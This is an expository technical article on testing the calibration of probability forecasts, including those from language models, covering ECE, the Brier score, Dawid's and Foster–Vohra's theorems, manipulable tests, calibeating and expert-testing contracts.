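# Testing the calibration of language model probability forecasts when true event rates are unknown

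## What a calibration test compares and why the true rate is never seen

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is, such as 0.7 for rain in Denver tomorrow or 0.02 for a borrower defaulting within the year. Meteorologists have published such forecasts for decades, and language models now produce them for elections, prices and the chance that one of their own answers is right. The *forecaster* is the person, language model or other algorithm that produces the probability. The *outcome* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not.

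Checking a forecast of 0.7 directly would mean comparing it with the *event rate*, the true probability of the event given the information available beforehand. Nobody can do this, because we only observe whether the event happens. A 70% chance of rain in Denver tomorrow is consistent with both rain and a dry day.

A calibration test therefore looks at many forecasts together. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among the events to which it gave probability p, a share p occurred. For example, it rains on 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) studied this criterion for forecasts made day after day. The criterion appealed to Dawid because it doesn't require the days to be alike or use the "true" probability of rain on any of them. An existing proposal defined that probability as the frequency of rain among all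 days that are identical in every relevant respect. Dawid doubted that anyone could select such days in practice, or that two forecasters would agree on the selection.

Philosophers of science call this difficulty the reference class problem. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, illustrate it with an insurer who wants the probability that a woman named Alice will die within twelve months. The insurer could use the death rate among women her age, or the different rate among women her age with high blood pressure. Adding her weight, job and vaccination record soon makes the group too small to support any estimate. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026), in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, make the same point about the winner of the 2028 US presidential election, an event with no repetitions to count. Averages over large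 groups can still be measured, and calibration groups events by their forecast probabilities.

### Ten forecasts of 0.7

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to each of ten events, and seven of them occur. This record is perfectly calibrated. It fits equally well with ten events that each had a true rate of 0.7 and with seven events that were certain and three that were impossible. In the second case, all ten forecasts were wrong, but the errors cancel because seven forecasts were too low by 0.3 and three were too high by 0.7, a total of 2.1 in each direction.

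A longer record cannot distinguish events of rate 0.7 from a mix of certain and impossible events if the number of certain events may itself vary by chance. If that number were fixed at seven in every ten, a longer record would help, because every batch of ten would produce exactly seven occurrences, whereas ten independent events of rate 0.7 do so only about 27% of the time. Roth and colleagues describe two worlds. In one, every day has a rain rate of 1/2. In the other, God picked a random subset of days before the start of time and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. The outcomes follow the same distribution in both worlds, so no amount of weather records can separate them.

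### Measuring calibration and accuracy

The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Let T be the number of forecasts, $n_p$ the number of times the forecaster said p, and $\bar{y}_p$ the share of those events that occurred. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{p} \frac{n_p}{T}\,\left|\,\bar{y}_p - p\,\right|.$$

If a forecaster says 0.9 fifty times and the event occurs 40 of those times, and says 0.2 fifty times and the event occurs 10 of those times, the gap is 0.1 at 0.9 and zero at 0.2. The ECE, which averages the gap over all the forecasts, is therefore 0.05. When forecasts take many different values, few values recur, so analysts sort the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the events occurred. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense,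 2026) gives this binned version as the standard one for language models, and warns that the result depends on the choice of bins and that the estimate is biased, which matters most in small records.

An ECE of zero is compatible with knowing very little. Dawid noted that a forecaster who announced the long-run frequency of rain every single day would be calibrated, though nobody could learn from him which days would be wet. To measure accuracy one needs a score that looks at each forecast and its own outcome. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave meteorologists such a score. In the form now common for yes-or-no events, the *Brier score* is the average squared difference between forecast $p_t$ and outcome $y_t$:

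$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - y_t)^2.$$

Zero is the best possible value and 1 the worst. The following forecasters all face the same ten events, of which seven occur.

| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every event | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 for every event | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 for five events (four occur), 0.6 for the other five (three occur) | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 for the seven that occur, 0 for the three that do not | 0 | 0 |

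ECE separates only the overconfident forecaster from the rest, while the Brier score also ranks the calibrated forecasters by how well they tell the events apart.

A little algebra shows what the Brier score can reveal about event rates. If an event has rate q and the forecaster says p, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The squared gap $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p = q$, so a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its true belief. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a *proper scoring rule*. The remaining term, $q(1-q)$, reflects the unpredictability of the event, and no forecaster can remove it. The score of 0.21 in the example could mean that all ten events had a rate of 0.7 and no forecaster could have expected to do better, or that the outcomes were fixed in advance and the forecaster missed every sign of them.

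Comparing forecasters on the same events is more informative, because each event's unpredictability adds the same amount to every forecaster's expected Brier score. Subtracting one expected score from another removes that amount, and the difference shows whose forecasts are closer, in average squared distance, to the event rates. Roth and colleagues argue that someone convinced that every day has a rain rate of 1/2 must admit this is false if another forecaster has a lower squared error on new days. A single score is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.186 for forecasts drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4o. On a set of questions of which a quarter come true, a constant forecast of 0.25 would score 0.1875.

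Chance also blurs the comparison of forecasts with frequencies. Suppose a forecaster says 0.7 a hundred times and each event really has a rate of 0.7. The number of occurrences will seldom be exactly 70. If the events are independent, the standard error of the observed share, its typical distance from 0.7, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046.$$

If a forecaster gives 100 events a probability of 0.7 and 65 of them occur, the count is just over one standard error below the expected 70. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see 65 or fewer about one time in six, so this result does not prove that the forecasts are miscalibrated. It takes about 336 forecasts of 0.7 for a gap of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, and most records spread their forecasts over many values.

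### Getting a probability from a language model

Unlike a weather forecaster, who publishes one probability, a language model can produce several for the same question, and an evaluator has to choose among them before testing.

The simplest way to get a probability forecast from a language model is to ask for one. One prompt in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) calls the model "an informed and well-calibrated forecaster" and tells it to respond with only a number between 0 and 1. According to *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), earlier work on forecasting with language models typically took the stated number as the forecast. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that models' stated confidence is mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly in multiples of 5.

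An evaluator can also take a forecast from the probabilities the model computes as it writes. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the question calls for Yes or No, the evaluator can use the probability of "Yes" as the forecast. For a longer answer, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that the probabilities of the permitted answers can add up to less than one, since the model may also give some probability to other text, such as "Probably". It also observes that neither of the usual forms of training, on predicting the next token and on human preferences between answers, requires an answer's probability to match how often it is right.

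An evaluator can also ask the model the same question many times and use the share of Yes answers as the forecast. If 14 of 20 sampled answers are Yes, the forecast is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.10 from the sampling alone. This works for commercial models whose token probabilities are not public. When the model answers immediately, the share of Yes answers approximates the token probability if the answers are sampled from the model's own probabilities.

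The share of sampled answers that are Yes can differ sharply from the token probability of "Yes" when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Once the reasoning has reached Yes, the next token is almost sure to be "Yes", however uncertain the model was at the start. If 14 of 20 chains of reasoning end in a near-certain Yes and the other six in a near-certain No, the share is 0.7, but the token probability after any single chain is close to 1 or 0. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) therefore treats an answer's probability as an average over many sampled chains. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a small experiment on an extreme version of the effect, using models that process images as well as text. On 200 problems, the model reasoned and answered repeatedly, with all its earlier reasoning and answers in its context. The first answer was uncertain, but from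 the second round on, the answer's probability was close to 1.

The stated number can differ from both the token probability and the share of samples for a more basic reason, which Wagner and Abend (2025) explain in *Express Your Doubts*. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model trained to continue text will write "heads" about as often as people write it in that context, which need not be 60%. A model trained to give correct answers should predict heads every time, because that maximizes its chance of being right, so the token probability and the share of samples will both be 1. The correct answer is 0.6 only if the model is asked for the probability itself. Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should ask the model to state it, and that much of what researchers have called overconfidence in token probabilities comes from confusing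 two different quantities. They concede that the stated numbers are often poorly calibrated too, and their argument doesn't show which number does better in a test.

Evidence is mixed on whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated, partly because token probability depends so heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four sets of factual questions. They held fixed each answer, its stated confidence and its label as right or wrong, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Switching between these two contexts changed the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by 0.287 on average,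 about as much as the average difference itself (0.304). It also changed which signal was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. For real forecasting questions, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared the two signals on 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item from the forecasting site Metaculus and found that neither was clearly better. However, their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and they judged the signals against the human crowd's forecast because the right degree of confidence is not observable.

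A calibration result therefore depends on both the model and how it is questioned. Developers publish few such results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration, though they call their review an illustration and not a full survey.

### Forecast, outcome, next forecast

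In practice, forecasters make their forecasts in sequence. Dawid's weatherman forecasts tomorrow's weather today, having seen how yesterday's forecast turned out. Researchers call this the *online* setting. In round t, the forecaster states a probability $p_t$, and then the outcome $y_t$ becomes known. Both are added to the history the forecaster can use in round t + 1. A person or program, called the *grader*, decides what counts as an occurrence and records the outcome. For now, we assume the grader makes no mistakes.

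The events need not resemble one another or be independent. Round 12 may concern a by-election and round 13 the price of copper, and the result of one may bear on the other. Suppose that whenever the forecaster says 0.7, the event rate given everything that has happened so far is 0.7. Then, by an argument Dawid gives, the outcomes behave like independent tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, however closely the events are related, so the standard error of 0.046 for a hundred forecasts still holds. It does not hold for a hundred forecasts issued on the same morning about a hundred districts in one election, because a single national swing can move all the results together.

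Theorists usually study the worst case. They let an *adaptive adversary* choose the outcomes, an imagined opponent who may react to all past forecasts and outcomes. A guarantee that holds against such an opponent holds for any ordinary source of events under the same rules. Theorists also tend to count the error as a total and leave out the division by T. In *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) the calibration error after T rounds is

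$$\sum_{p}\,\Bigl|\sum_{t:\,p_t = p} (p - y_t)\Bigr|,$$

which is T times the ECE. A hundred forecasts of 0.7 with 65 occurrences have an ECE of 0.05 per forecast and a total error of 5. The forecaster in this game never learns the probability with which the adversary picks a 1, as *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) spells out, and has one protection: the adversary must fix each outcome without seeing the current forecast.

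## Tests that can be passed without knowledge of the events

Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster who reports the true event rates passes a calibration test in the long run. In the 1990s, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can also pass, even when an adaptive adversary chooses the outcomes. Researchers have since looked for tests that only an informed forecaster can pass, and for other ways to measure what a forecaster knows.

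### Dawid's theorem

Suppose Dawid's weatherman always reports the probability of rain given everything known so far. An evaluator picks a set of days and compares the average forecast on those days with the share that were wet. The evaluator may pick days by any rule, including one based on past weather and the forecast itself, as long as it determines whether a day counts before that day's outcome is known. Picking days with forecasts close to 0.7 gives the ordinary calibration test, while picking days that follow a wet day gives a different one.

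Let $\xi_t$ be 1 if the evaluator picks day t and 0 otherwise, and let n be the number of days picked up to day T. Dawid's theorem says that if n grows without limit, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t\,(y_t-p_t)\;\to\;0$$

with probability one. The condition on timing is essential. An evaluator who could choose days after seeing the weather could choose only dry ones, and the share of rain would be zero whatever the forecasts had been.

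The proof treats the forecast errors $y_t - p_t$ like winnings from fair bets, which a gambler cannot turn into an expected profit by choosing when to bet. Each error has an expected value of zero given everything known the day before, because $p_t$ is the conditional probability of rain. The evaluator decides whether to count each day using only past information, so the errors on the chosen days also have an expected value of zero. Their running sum is a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. An evaluator therefore cannot make a truthful forecaster look biased by choosing which days to count.

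The errors on different days are also uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most 1/4. The sum of n errors therefore has a standard deviation of at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{n}$, and their average has a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. To show that the average converges with probability one, Dawid divides the nth chosen error by n and sums the results. The variance of this series is at most $\tfrac14(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots)=\pi^2/24$, so the series converges, and a standard lemma implies that the average error converges to zero.

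In the theorem, "probability one" refers to the forecaster's own beliefs. The forecaster really will be calibrated if those beliefs match the process that produces the weather, but otherwise the theorem implies only that the forecaster is certain of being calibrated. This troubled Dawid because a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability must dismiss the possibility of long-run miscalibration, however bad the record so far. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, asked what finite record should change such a forecaster's mind, given that no finite record constrains the long-run limit.

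Dawid also showed that a forecaster needs to know very little to pass the ordinary test. Suppose a forecaster treats rain as the toss of a coin with unknown bias and, after r wet days out of n, gives the probability of rain the next day as $(r+1)/(n+2)$. If the share of wet days converges to some value, the forecasts converge to the same value, so the forecaster is calibrated even if wet days come in long spells that the forecaster ignores. Testing only the days that follow a wet day would reveal the mistake.

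Dawid wondered whether some forecasting rule could be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes, and thought it "doubtful, although not impossible".

### Oakes's counterexample

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated for every possible sequence of events. Anyone who knows such a rule and the history can work out the next forecast p in advance. Oakes constructs a sequence in which each event occurs with a probability $f(p)$ that depends on the forecast and never equals p. Among events with forecast p, the share that occurs then approaches $f(p)$, so the forecaster is miscalibrated at every value it keeps using.

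In a simpler version of the argument, the event occurs exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. For a forecast p below 1/2, all the events with that forecast occur, so the gap between frequency and forecast is $1-p$, which is more than 1/2. For a forecast p of 1/2 or more, none of them occur, so the gap is p. The ECE is an average of these gaps, so it is at least 1/2 after any number of rounds. A forecaster who always said 0.5 would have an ECE of exactly 1/2, because none of the events would occur.

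The forecaster who announces $(r+1)/(n+2)$ would produce this record:

| Round | Occurrences so far | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 3/7 | 1 |

The outcomes alternate forever and the forecasts approach 1/2, which is also the long-run frequency of 1s. An evaluator who put every forecast between 0.45 and 0.55 in one bin would eventually find almost no miscalibration. But every forecast of exactly 1/2 precedes a 0 and every forecast just below 1/2 precedes a 1, so the ECE is about 1/2 when these values fall in separate bins. Ten equal-width bins separate them because two of the bins meet at 0.5.

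The adversary wins here because it knows which side of a sharp boundary the next forecast will fall on. A forecaster can hide this by choosing at random between neighbouring values.

### The Foster–Vohra theorem

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998), which came out as a technical report in 1991, proved that a forecaster who randomizes can pass a calibration test without any knowledge of the events. It describes forecasting as a game against nature that the forecaster wins if allowed to randomize and loses otherwise. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

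In *Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules*, Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues divide each round of the game into three steps. The forecaster chooses a probability distribution over possible forecasts, the adversary picks the outcome, and the forecaster then draws its forecast from the distribution. An adversary that knows the forecaster's algorithm can work out the distribution but not which forecast will be drawn.

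Randomizing helps only if the adversary fixes the outcome before seeing the draw. Otherwise, the adversary could again make the event occur exactly when the forecast was below 1/2. A forecaster can face the same problem when a forecast is published early enough to influence the event.

### Proof by the minimax theorem

Hart gave a short proof in 1995 and later wrote it up with explicit error bounds. The proof starts with an easier problem, in which the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy. That strategy may involve chance, so in each round the forecaster computes the probability of a 1 given the history and rounds it to the nearest of $m$ evenly spaced grid points, $1/(2m), 3/(2m), \dots, (2m-1)/(2m)$.

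Rounding moves each forecast by at most $1/(2m)$, which adds at most $T/(2m)$ to the total calibration error over T rounds. The rest of the error comes from chance. If the forecaster uses a grid point n times, the number of occurrences differs from the sum of the event rates by about $\tfrac12\sqrt{n}$ at most, for the same reason as in Dawid's theorem. These deviations add up to the most when the forecaster uses all m points equally often, T/m times each, which gives $m\times\tfrac12\sqrt{T/m}=\tfrac12\sqrt{mT}$. The expected total error is therefore at most

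$$\frac{T}{2m}+\frac{\sqrt{mT}}{2}.$$

A finer grid reduces the rounding error but spreads the forecasts over more points, each with its own noise. Setting the number of grid points to $m=T^{1/3}$ balances the two terms and gives a total of $T^{2/3}$, or an ECE of $T^{-1/3}$. For example, with 8,000 rounds and 20 grid points, each term is 200, the total is 400, and the expected ECE is at most 0.05.

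The forecaster doesn't know the adversary's strategy, but by von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, it doesn't need to. The theorem applies to games with two players and finitely many strategies, if both players may randomize. If a player has a good reply to each strategy of the opponent, the player also has a single randomized strategy that does equally well, in expectation, against all of them. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who knows how likely the opponent is to make each move can at least break even on average. A player who doesn't know this can guarantee the same by choosing each move a third of the time.

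The forecasting game is finite because it has T rounds, two outcomes and m grid points. A forecaster who knew the adversary's strategy could do well by rounding the known probabilities to the grid. Therefore, a single randomized forecasting strategy has an expected total error of at most $T^{2/3}$ against every adversary. Later work has slightly lowered the exponent.

### An explicit algorithm

The minimax theorem proves that the strategy exists but doesn't construct it. Hart calls the procedure in Foster and Hart's *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (2022) the simplest explicit one. Their approach, *forecast hedging*, is to choose forecasts so that the expected track record can only improve. The algorithm below uses a similar idea and needs only a tally of past forecasts and outcomes.

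Divide the range from 0 to 1 into m intervals of width 1/m and use their midpoints as the possible forecasts. A midpoint's record is acceptable if the share of its events that occurred lies within its interval. If too many occurred, the *excess* is the number of occurrences above what the upper end of the interval would imply. If too few occurred, the *deficit* is the number missing compared with the lower end. In each round:

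1. If some midpoint has neither an excess nor a deficit, forecast it. An unused midpoint qualifies.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring midpoints where the lower one has an excess E and the upper one has a deficit D.
3. Forecast the lower midpoint with probability $D/(D+E)$ and the upper one with probability $E/(D+E)$.

The pair in step 2 always exists. The lowest interval starts at 0, so its midpoint can't have a deficit, and the highest ends at 1, so its midpoint can't have an excess. If every midpoint has one or the other, the lowest must have an excess and the highest a deficit, so excess must change to deficit between two neighboring midpoints.

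Suppose the forecaster has said 0.45 twenty times and 13 of those events occurred. The interval for that forecast runs from 0.4 to 0.5, so at most 10 occurrences were acceptable and the excess is 3. It has also said 0.55 twenty times and 9 of those events occurred, where at least 10 were needed, so the deficit is 1. If no midpoint has an acceptable record, the forecaster can say 0.45 with probability 1/4 and 0.55 with probability 3/4. If the event occurs, the excess rises to 3.5 after a forecast of 0.45, or the deficit falls to 0.5 after a forecast of 0.55. If it doesn't occur, the excess falls to 2.5 or the deficit rises to 1.5. The expected sum of the squared excess and deficit rises from 10 to 10.25 whether or not the event occurs, so the adversary gains nothing by its choice of outcome.

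The same cancellation happens in general. Let b be the boundary shared by the two intervals. The outcome y changes the excess by $y-b$ if the forecaster draws the lower midpoint, and changes the deficit by $b-y$ if it draws the upper one. The leading part of the expected change in the sum of squares is

$$2\left[\frac{D}{D+E}\,E\,(y-b)+\frac{E}{D+E}\,D\,(b-y)\right]=0.$$

The remaining term, $(y-b)^2$, is at most 1. Step 1 also adds at most 1, so the expected sum of squares after T rounds is at most T, and the excesses and deficits of the m midpoints add up to at most $\sqrt{mT}$ in expectation. Measuring from the midpoints instead of the ends of the intervals adds at most $T/(2m)$. With $m=T^{1/3}$, the total calibration error is at most $1.5\,T^{2/3}$, the same order as in Hart's proof.

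The algorithm does not use the content of the question, so it would give the same forecasts for rain, elections or the price of copper if the outcomes and random draws were the same.

### Stricter tests

An obvious response is to make the test harder by also checking calibration on selected rounds. Foster and colleagues give the example of weather that alternates between dry and wet. A forecaster who says 0.5 every day is calibrated but doesn't distinguish dry days from wet ones, and would fail a second test on even-numbered days alone. They call such additions *checking rules*. Each rule selects rounds using the history and the current forecast, and the forecaster must be calibrated on the rounds each rule selects.

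A forecaster who knows nothing about the events can pass any finite list of checking rules at once if the list is known in advance. Foster and colleagues prove a bound on the error per round that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds and grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rules. If one accepts a 5% chance that the error exceeds the bound, going from 10 rules to 1,000 raises the bound by about 27%. Their proof does not provide an efficient algorithm for complicated sets of rules.

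*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) states the problem more generally. A test takes forecasts and outcomes and returns pass or fail. A reasonable test should rarely fail a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever process produces the events. A test is *manipulable* if a forecaster who does not know the event rates can randomize forecasts in a way that passes with high probability on every possible sequence of outcomes.

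Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that if a test uses a finite record and a truthful forecaster is likely to pass it, then someone who knows nothing about the events can also be likely to pass. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) reproduces the argument. Suppose that a forecaster who knows the process behind the events and reports its probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, whatever the process. By a version of the minimax theorem, a forecaster who doesn't know the process can use a single method of randomizing forecasts that passes with a probability arbitrarily close to 95% against every process. The proof doesn't depend on the details of the test, so adding more statistics doesn't help.

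The restriction to tests that truthful forecasters pass matters because some tests without this property cannot be manipulated. One example is a rule that fails everyone with a Brier score above 0.2. It would also fail a forecaster who truthfully said 0.5 for a series of fair coin tosses, since that forecaster would score 0.25. To avoid failing truthful forecasters in this way, the evaluator would need to know how predictable the events are.

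Eran Shmaya extended the result in 2008 to tests that use an infinite record, provided that the tests are *prequential*. A prequential test uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed, so calibration tests are prequential. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that even when the tester picks a prequential test at random, a forecaster who knows the odds of each test being picked can pass with high probability on every sequence of outcomes, counting both the forecaster's random choices and the tester's.

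These theorems establish that a passing strategy exists, but finding it may be hard. Olszewski and Sandroni cite a prequential test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra that is computationally demanding to manipulate. They also note that no single strategy can manipulate every prequential test. Computational difficulty does not protect the calibration test, since the algorithm that passes it is only a few lines long.

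### The global category test

To build a non-manipulable test, Olszewski and Sandroni required the forecaster to provide a complete theory at the start, giving the probability of a 1 after every possible history. The tester can then use the theory's forecasts for histories that never happened.

The test uses a fixed list of infinite sequences that together come close to every possible sequence, such as all the sequences with finitely many 1s. For each number k = 1, 2, 3, … and each position i on the list, the tester chooses a length long enough that the theory gives a total probability of at most $2^{-(k+i)}$ to other sequences that match the ith sequence for that long. The test rejects the theory if, for every k, the actual outcomes match some sequence on the list for the required length, unless the outcomes are themselves a sequence on the list.

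For a given k, the probability of rejecting a true theory is at most $2^{-(k+1)}+2^{-(k+2)}+\dots=2^{-k}$. Rejection requires a match for every k, so the probability of rejecting a true theory is zero.

Drawing a theory at random does not guarantee that an ignorant forecaster will pass. Different theories require different lengths of match, but for each listed sequence, some length suffices for nearly all the theories the forecaster might draw. Outcomes that match listed sequences for these longer stretches lead to rejection with probability one. For every random strategy, the sequences on which it is sure to fail form a *topologically large* set, meaning that the set's complement is a countable union of nowhere dense sets.

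A large set in this sense can still be very improbable. Take the theory that the outcomes are fair coin tosses, for which the ith sequence requires a match of k + i rounds. Suppose the list starts with the sequence of all zeros and continues in order of the position of the last 1. Then the test rejects the theory only if the outcomes repeatedly contain extraordinarily long runs of zeros. A run that begins after a 1 in round 20 would have to continue past round 524,000 to count. The test would not reject the theory if the outcomes repeated the pattern 1, 1, 0 forever, although any ordinary statistical test would quickly reject it.

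Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that their test is likely to reject an ignorant forecaster, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. They also cite a result that, for any test of this general kind and any finite set of processes, a forecaster can randomize so that its theory is unlikely to fail, whichever of those processes generates the data. The tester can combine the category test with any other test, including calibration, and the combination remains non-manipulable. Another version rejects after finitely many rounds but has a small chance of rejecting a true theory. A tester of language models would still need the model's forecasts for every possible history.

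Sandroni and Shmaya showed that a tester can avoid asking for a complete theory by assuming that the process is *exchangeable*, which means that the probability of a record depends on how many 1s it contains and not on their order. By de Finetti's theorem, such a process behaves like repeated tosses of a coin whose bias q was drawn from some distribution, so the forecaster's claim is in effect about the distribution of q.

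The tester can gradually work out that distribution from the forecasts. The first forecast is the average of q. If the first outcome is a 1, the product of the first two forecasts is the average of $q^2$, and later forecasts give the averages of higher powers in a similar way. The long-run frequency of 1s among the outcomes is q itself. With an infinite record, the tester therefore knows both the claimed distribution and the value drawn from it, and can apply the idea behind the category test to this pair.

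The construction fails for every finite record. A tester can estimate q as accurately as desired from a long enough record, but Sandroni's theorem still applies, so an ignorant forecaster can still pass. This half of the paper matters more for practical evaluation because every real record is finite.

### Calibeating

A pass-or-fail test asks whether a forecaster's probabilities could be true. One can ask instead how useful they are. In 2022, Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, argued that an evaluator who wants to identify expertise should use the Brier score, because a forecaster can always make its calibration error small. The Brier score splits into two parts:

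$$\mathrm{BS}=\sum_p\frac{n_p}{T}\,(p-\bar y_p)^2+\sum_p\frac{n_p}{T}\,\bar y_p(1-\bar y_p).$$

The first part of the Brier score measures miscalibration, using the squared gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies. The second, called *refinement*, measures how mixed the outcomes are among events with the same forecast. It is zero if the forecaster separates the events that occur from those that don't, whatever probabilities it gives the two groups. The forecaster who said 0.9 for ten events, of which seven occurred, had a Brier score of 0.25. Miscalibration contributed 0.04 of this and refinement 0.21. The hedging algorithm can reduce miscalibration to zero, but it has no information for separating the events that will occur from those that won't.

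Foster and Hart then asked whether one can repair a forecaster's calibration as the outcomes arrive without losing its ability to sort events. They call this *calibeating* because the new forecasts must beat the old Brier score by at least the old calibration error, which brings the score down to the old forecaster's refinement or lower. This need only hold up to an average error per forecast that approaches zero as the number of forecasts grows.

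One way to correct miscalibration is to replace each forecast with a running frequency. Whenever the original forecast is 0.9, the new forecast is the share of events previously given 0.9 that occurred. If events with a forecast of 0.9 happen 70% of the time, the new forecasts soon settle near 0.7. Compared with using the final frequency from the start, the running frequency adds at most 1/n to the total squared error on the nth use of a value, and at most $1+\ln n$ over n uses. If the original forecaster uses 11 different values over 10,000 rounds, the total is at most about 86, or 0.009 per forecast. If miscalibration adds more than that to the original forecaster's Brier score, the corrected forecasts will have a better score.

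*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this works for many scoring rules. The method runs a separate learning algorithm for each distinct value that the original forecaster uses, and its total excess loss is the sum of the excess losses of these algorithms. For the Brier score, this total grows in proportion to the number of distinct values times log T, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this order in the worst case. When there are several outside forecasters, the method corrects each one separately and then combines the results with a standard algorithm for following the best of several experts. This adds an excess loss that grows with the logarithm of the number of forecasters.

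The corrected forecasts need not be calibrated themselves, because calibeating controls only their overall score. Foster and Hart found a randomized procedure that achieves both calibration and calibeating. For yes-or-no events, Chen and colleagues give the first such procedure with the optimal calibeating rate, and its total squared calibration error grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. They assume that the outcomes and the outside forecasts are fixed in advance.

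Refinement, like the Brier score as a whole, cannot show whether a forecaster sorted the events badly or nobody could have sorted them. But calibeating separates the part of a poor score that a simple tally could fix from the rest.

### Contracts that only the informed accept

A tester can also learn what forecasters know from the bets they accept. Suppose the tester pays 1 for a theory and charges 10 if the theory fails a test. A truthful expert who fails 5% of the time gains 0.5 on average. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant forecaster can guarantee almost the same average gain. If it is non-manipulable, an ignorant forecaster would be sure to fail on some sequences and lose 9. A forecaster who judges offers by their worst case would then refuse, as Olszewski and Sandroni point out, but a less pessimistic one might accept.

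Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, redefine an expert as a forecaster who does not know the event rates at the outset but can acquire information, at some cost, after accepting the contract. A charlatan is a forecaster who cannot acquire information. Under their contract, the forecaster receives a payment u, names the outcome it considers least likely, and pays a penalty d if that outcome occurs.

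Their main example has two outcomes and two possible models. One model gives the first outcome a probability of 3/4, and the other gives it 1/4. An expert can run a pilot study that identifies the right model three times out of four. Without the study, someone who considers both models equally likely incurs the penalty half the time. An expert who runs the study and names the less likely outcome given its result incurs the penalty only 3/8 of the time.

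Suppose the penalty is 16, the study costs 1 and the payment is 7.5. A charlatan who considers the models equally likely expects a penalty of 8, and so a net loss of 0.5. An expert with the same belief pays for the study, which reduces the expected penalty to 6 and leaves an expected net gain of 0.5. An expert who already leans strongly towards one model can accept without running the study. Every expert therefore accepts, while a charlatan who considers the models about equally likely refuses.

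A charlatan who strongly favors one model will also accept the contract, however poor the reasons for that belief. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that for any contract every expert accepts, there are beliefs that would lead a charlatan to accept it too. They also prove that if learning is impossible, all charlatans accept any contract that all experts accept. Their contract therefore detects expertise only partly, and it requires the tester to know an upper limit on the cost of useful information and a lower limit on its benefit.

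### Language models with and without feedback

The algorithm that passes a calibration test without knowledge of the events needs a record of its past forecasts and their outcomes. A language model with frozen weights, whose prompt contains only the current question, has no such record. It therefore cannot detect that events it forecast at 0.45 have happened more than 45% of the time and that it should forecast 0.55 instead.

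No strategy can guarantee calibration without this feedback. Suppose a forecaster answers T questions without ever learning an outcome, and its average forecast is $\bar p$. Its ECE is at least the gap between $\bar p$ and the overall share of events that occur. This gap is $1-\bar p$ if every event occurs and $\bar p$ if none does. The forecaster cannot tell these two cases apart, and the gaps add up to 1, so its expected ECE is at least 1/2 in one of them. Therefore, if a frozen model is well calibrated on a large set of later events, either its forecasts reflected some information about those events or it was lucky.

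A language model's forecasts may reflect only the usual share of Yes outcomes, learned from older forecasting questions. Comparing their Brier score with that of a constant forecast would help to show whether they do.

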